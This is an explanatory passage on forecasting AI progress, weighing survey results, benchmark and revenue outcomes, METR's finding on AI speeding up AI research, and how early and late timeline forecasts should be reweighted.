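Benchmarks look useful by this standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo workers at every task before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark gains than those who expected it later.

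Respondents who forecast later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The survey was also a weak test of the two-camp picture, because 90% of its respondents expected the milestone by 2040 and so few of them would belong to the long camp.

Some forecasters also disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Erdil, who gives later dates because he doubts that benchmark scores are a good measure of progress towards the milestone, not because he expects slower gains. A high score therefore can't move much weight between their forecasts. Revenue or the amount of real work AI does might be a better test. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

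Todd gives more examples of forecasts that were too slow:

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
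| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

These results should move weight towards early dates, at least for milestones defined by what AI can do. The mathematics result is the most striking because it came almost three decades before the researchers' median forecast. The evidence is weaker for milestones defined by economic change. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

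Forecasts of a very early arrival haven't been perfect either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70–90%, which still makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison.

No one type of forecaster is always better at short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so it is weaker evidence about AI forecasts than Todd's comparison.

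The same news can affect people differently, as with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Lifland and colleagues updated their model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress as much as they inferred from METR's report. This works like removing dates that have passed. With a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

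Filtering a model's futures doesn't change the model's weight in the pool, though. Their model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up that large, so it should also lose weight to any rival that assigned a higher one. They looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's finding is evidence only about automating AI research. Forecasters with late dates often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but expect later progress to be slow because AI will need data from other fields. If so, both camps could have given METR's finding the same probability, and it should move little weight between them. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up.

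Some people have nevertheless changed their dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

The end of 2027 will be an early test. Suppose we give equal weight to two forecasts of whether AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One gives a 50% chance, the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues, and the other gives almost no chance. If 2028 begins without such AI, the early forecast's weight should fall from a half to about a third. This assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies pause development in 2027, a missed date will be little evidence against a forecast that assumed no pause.
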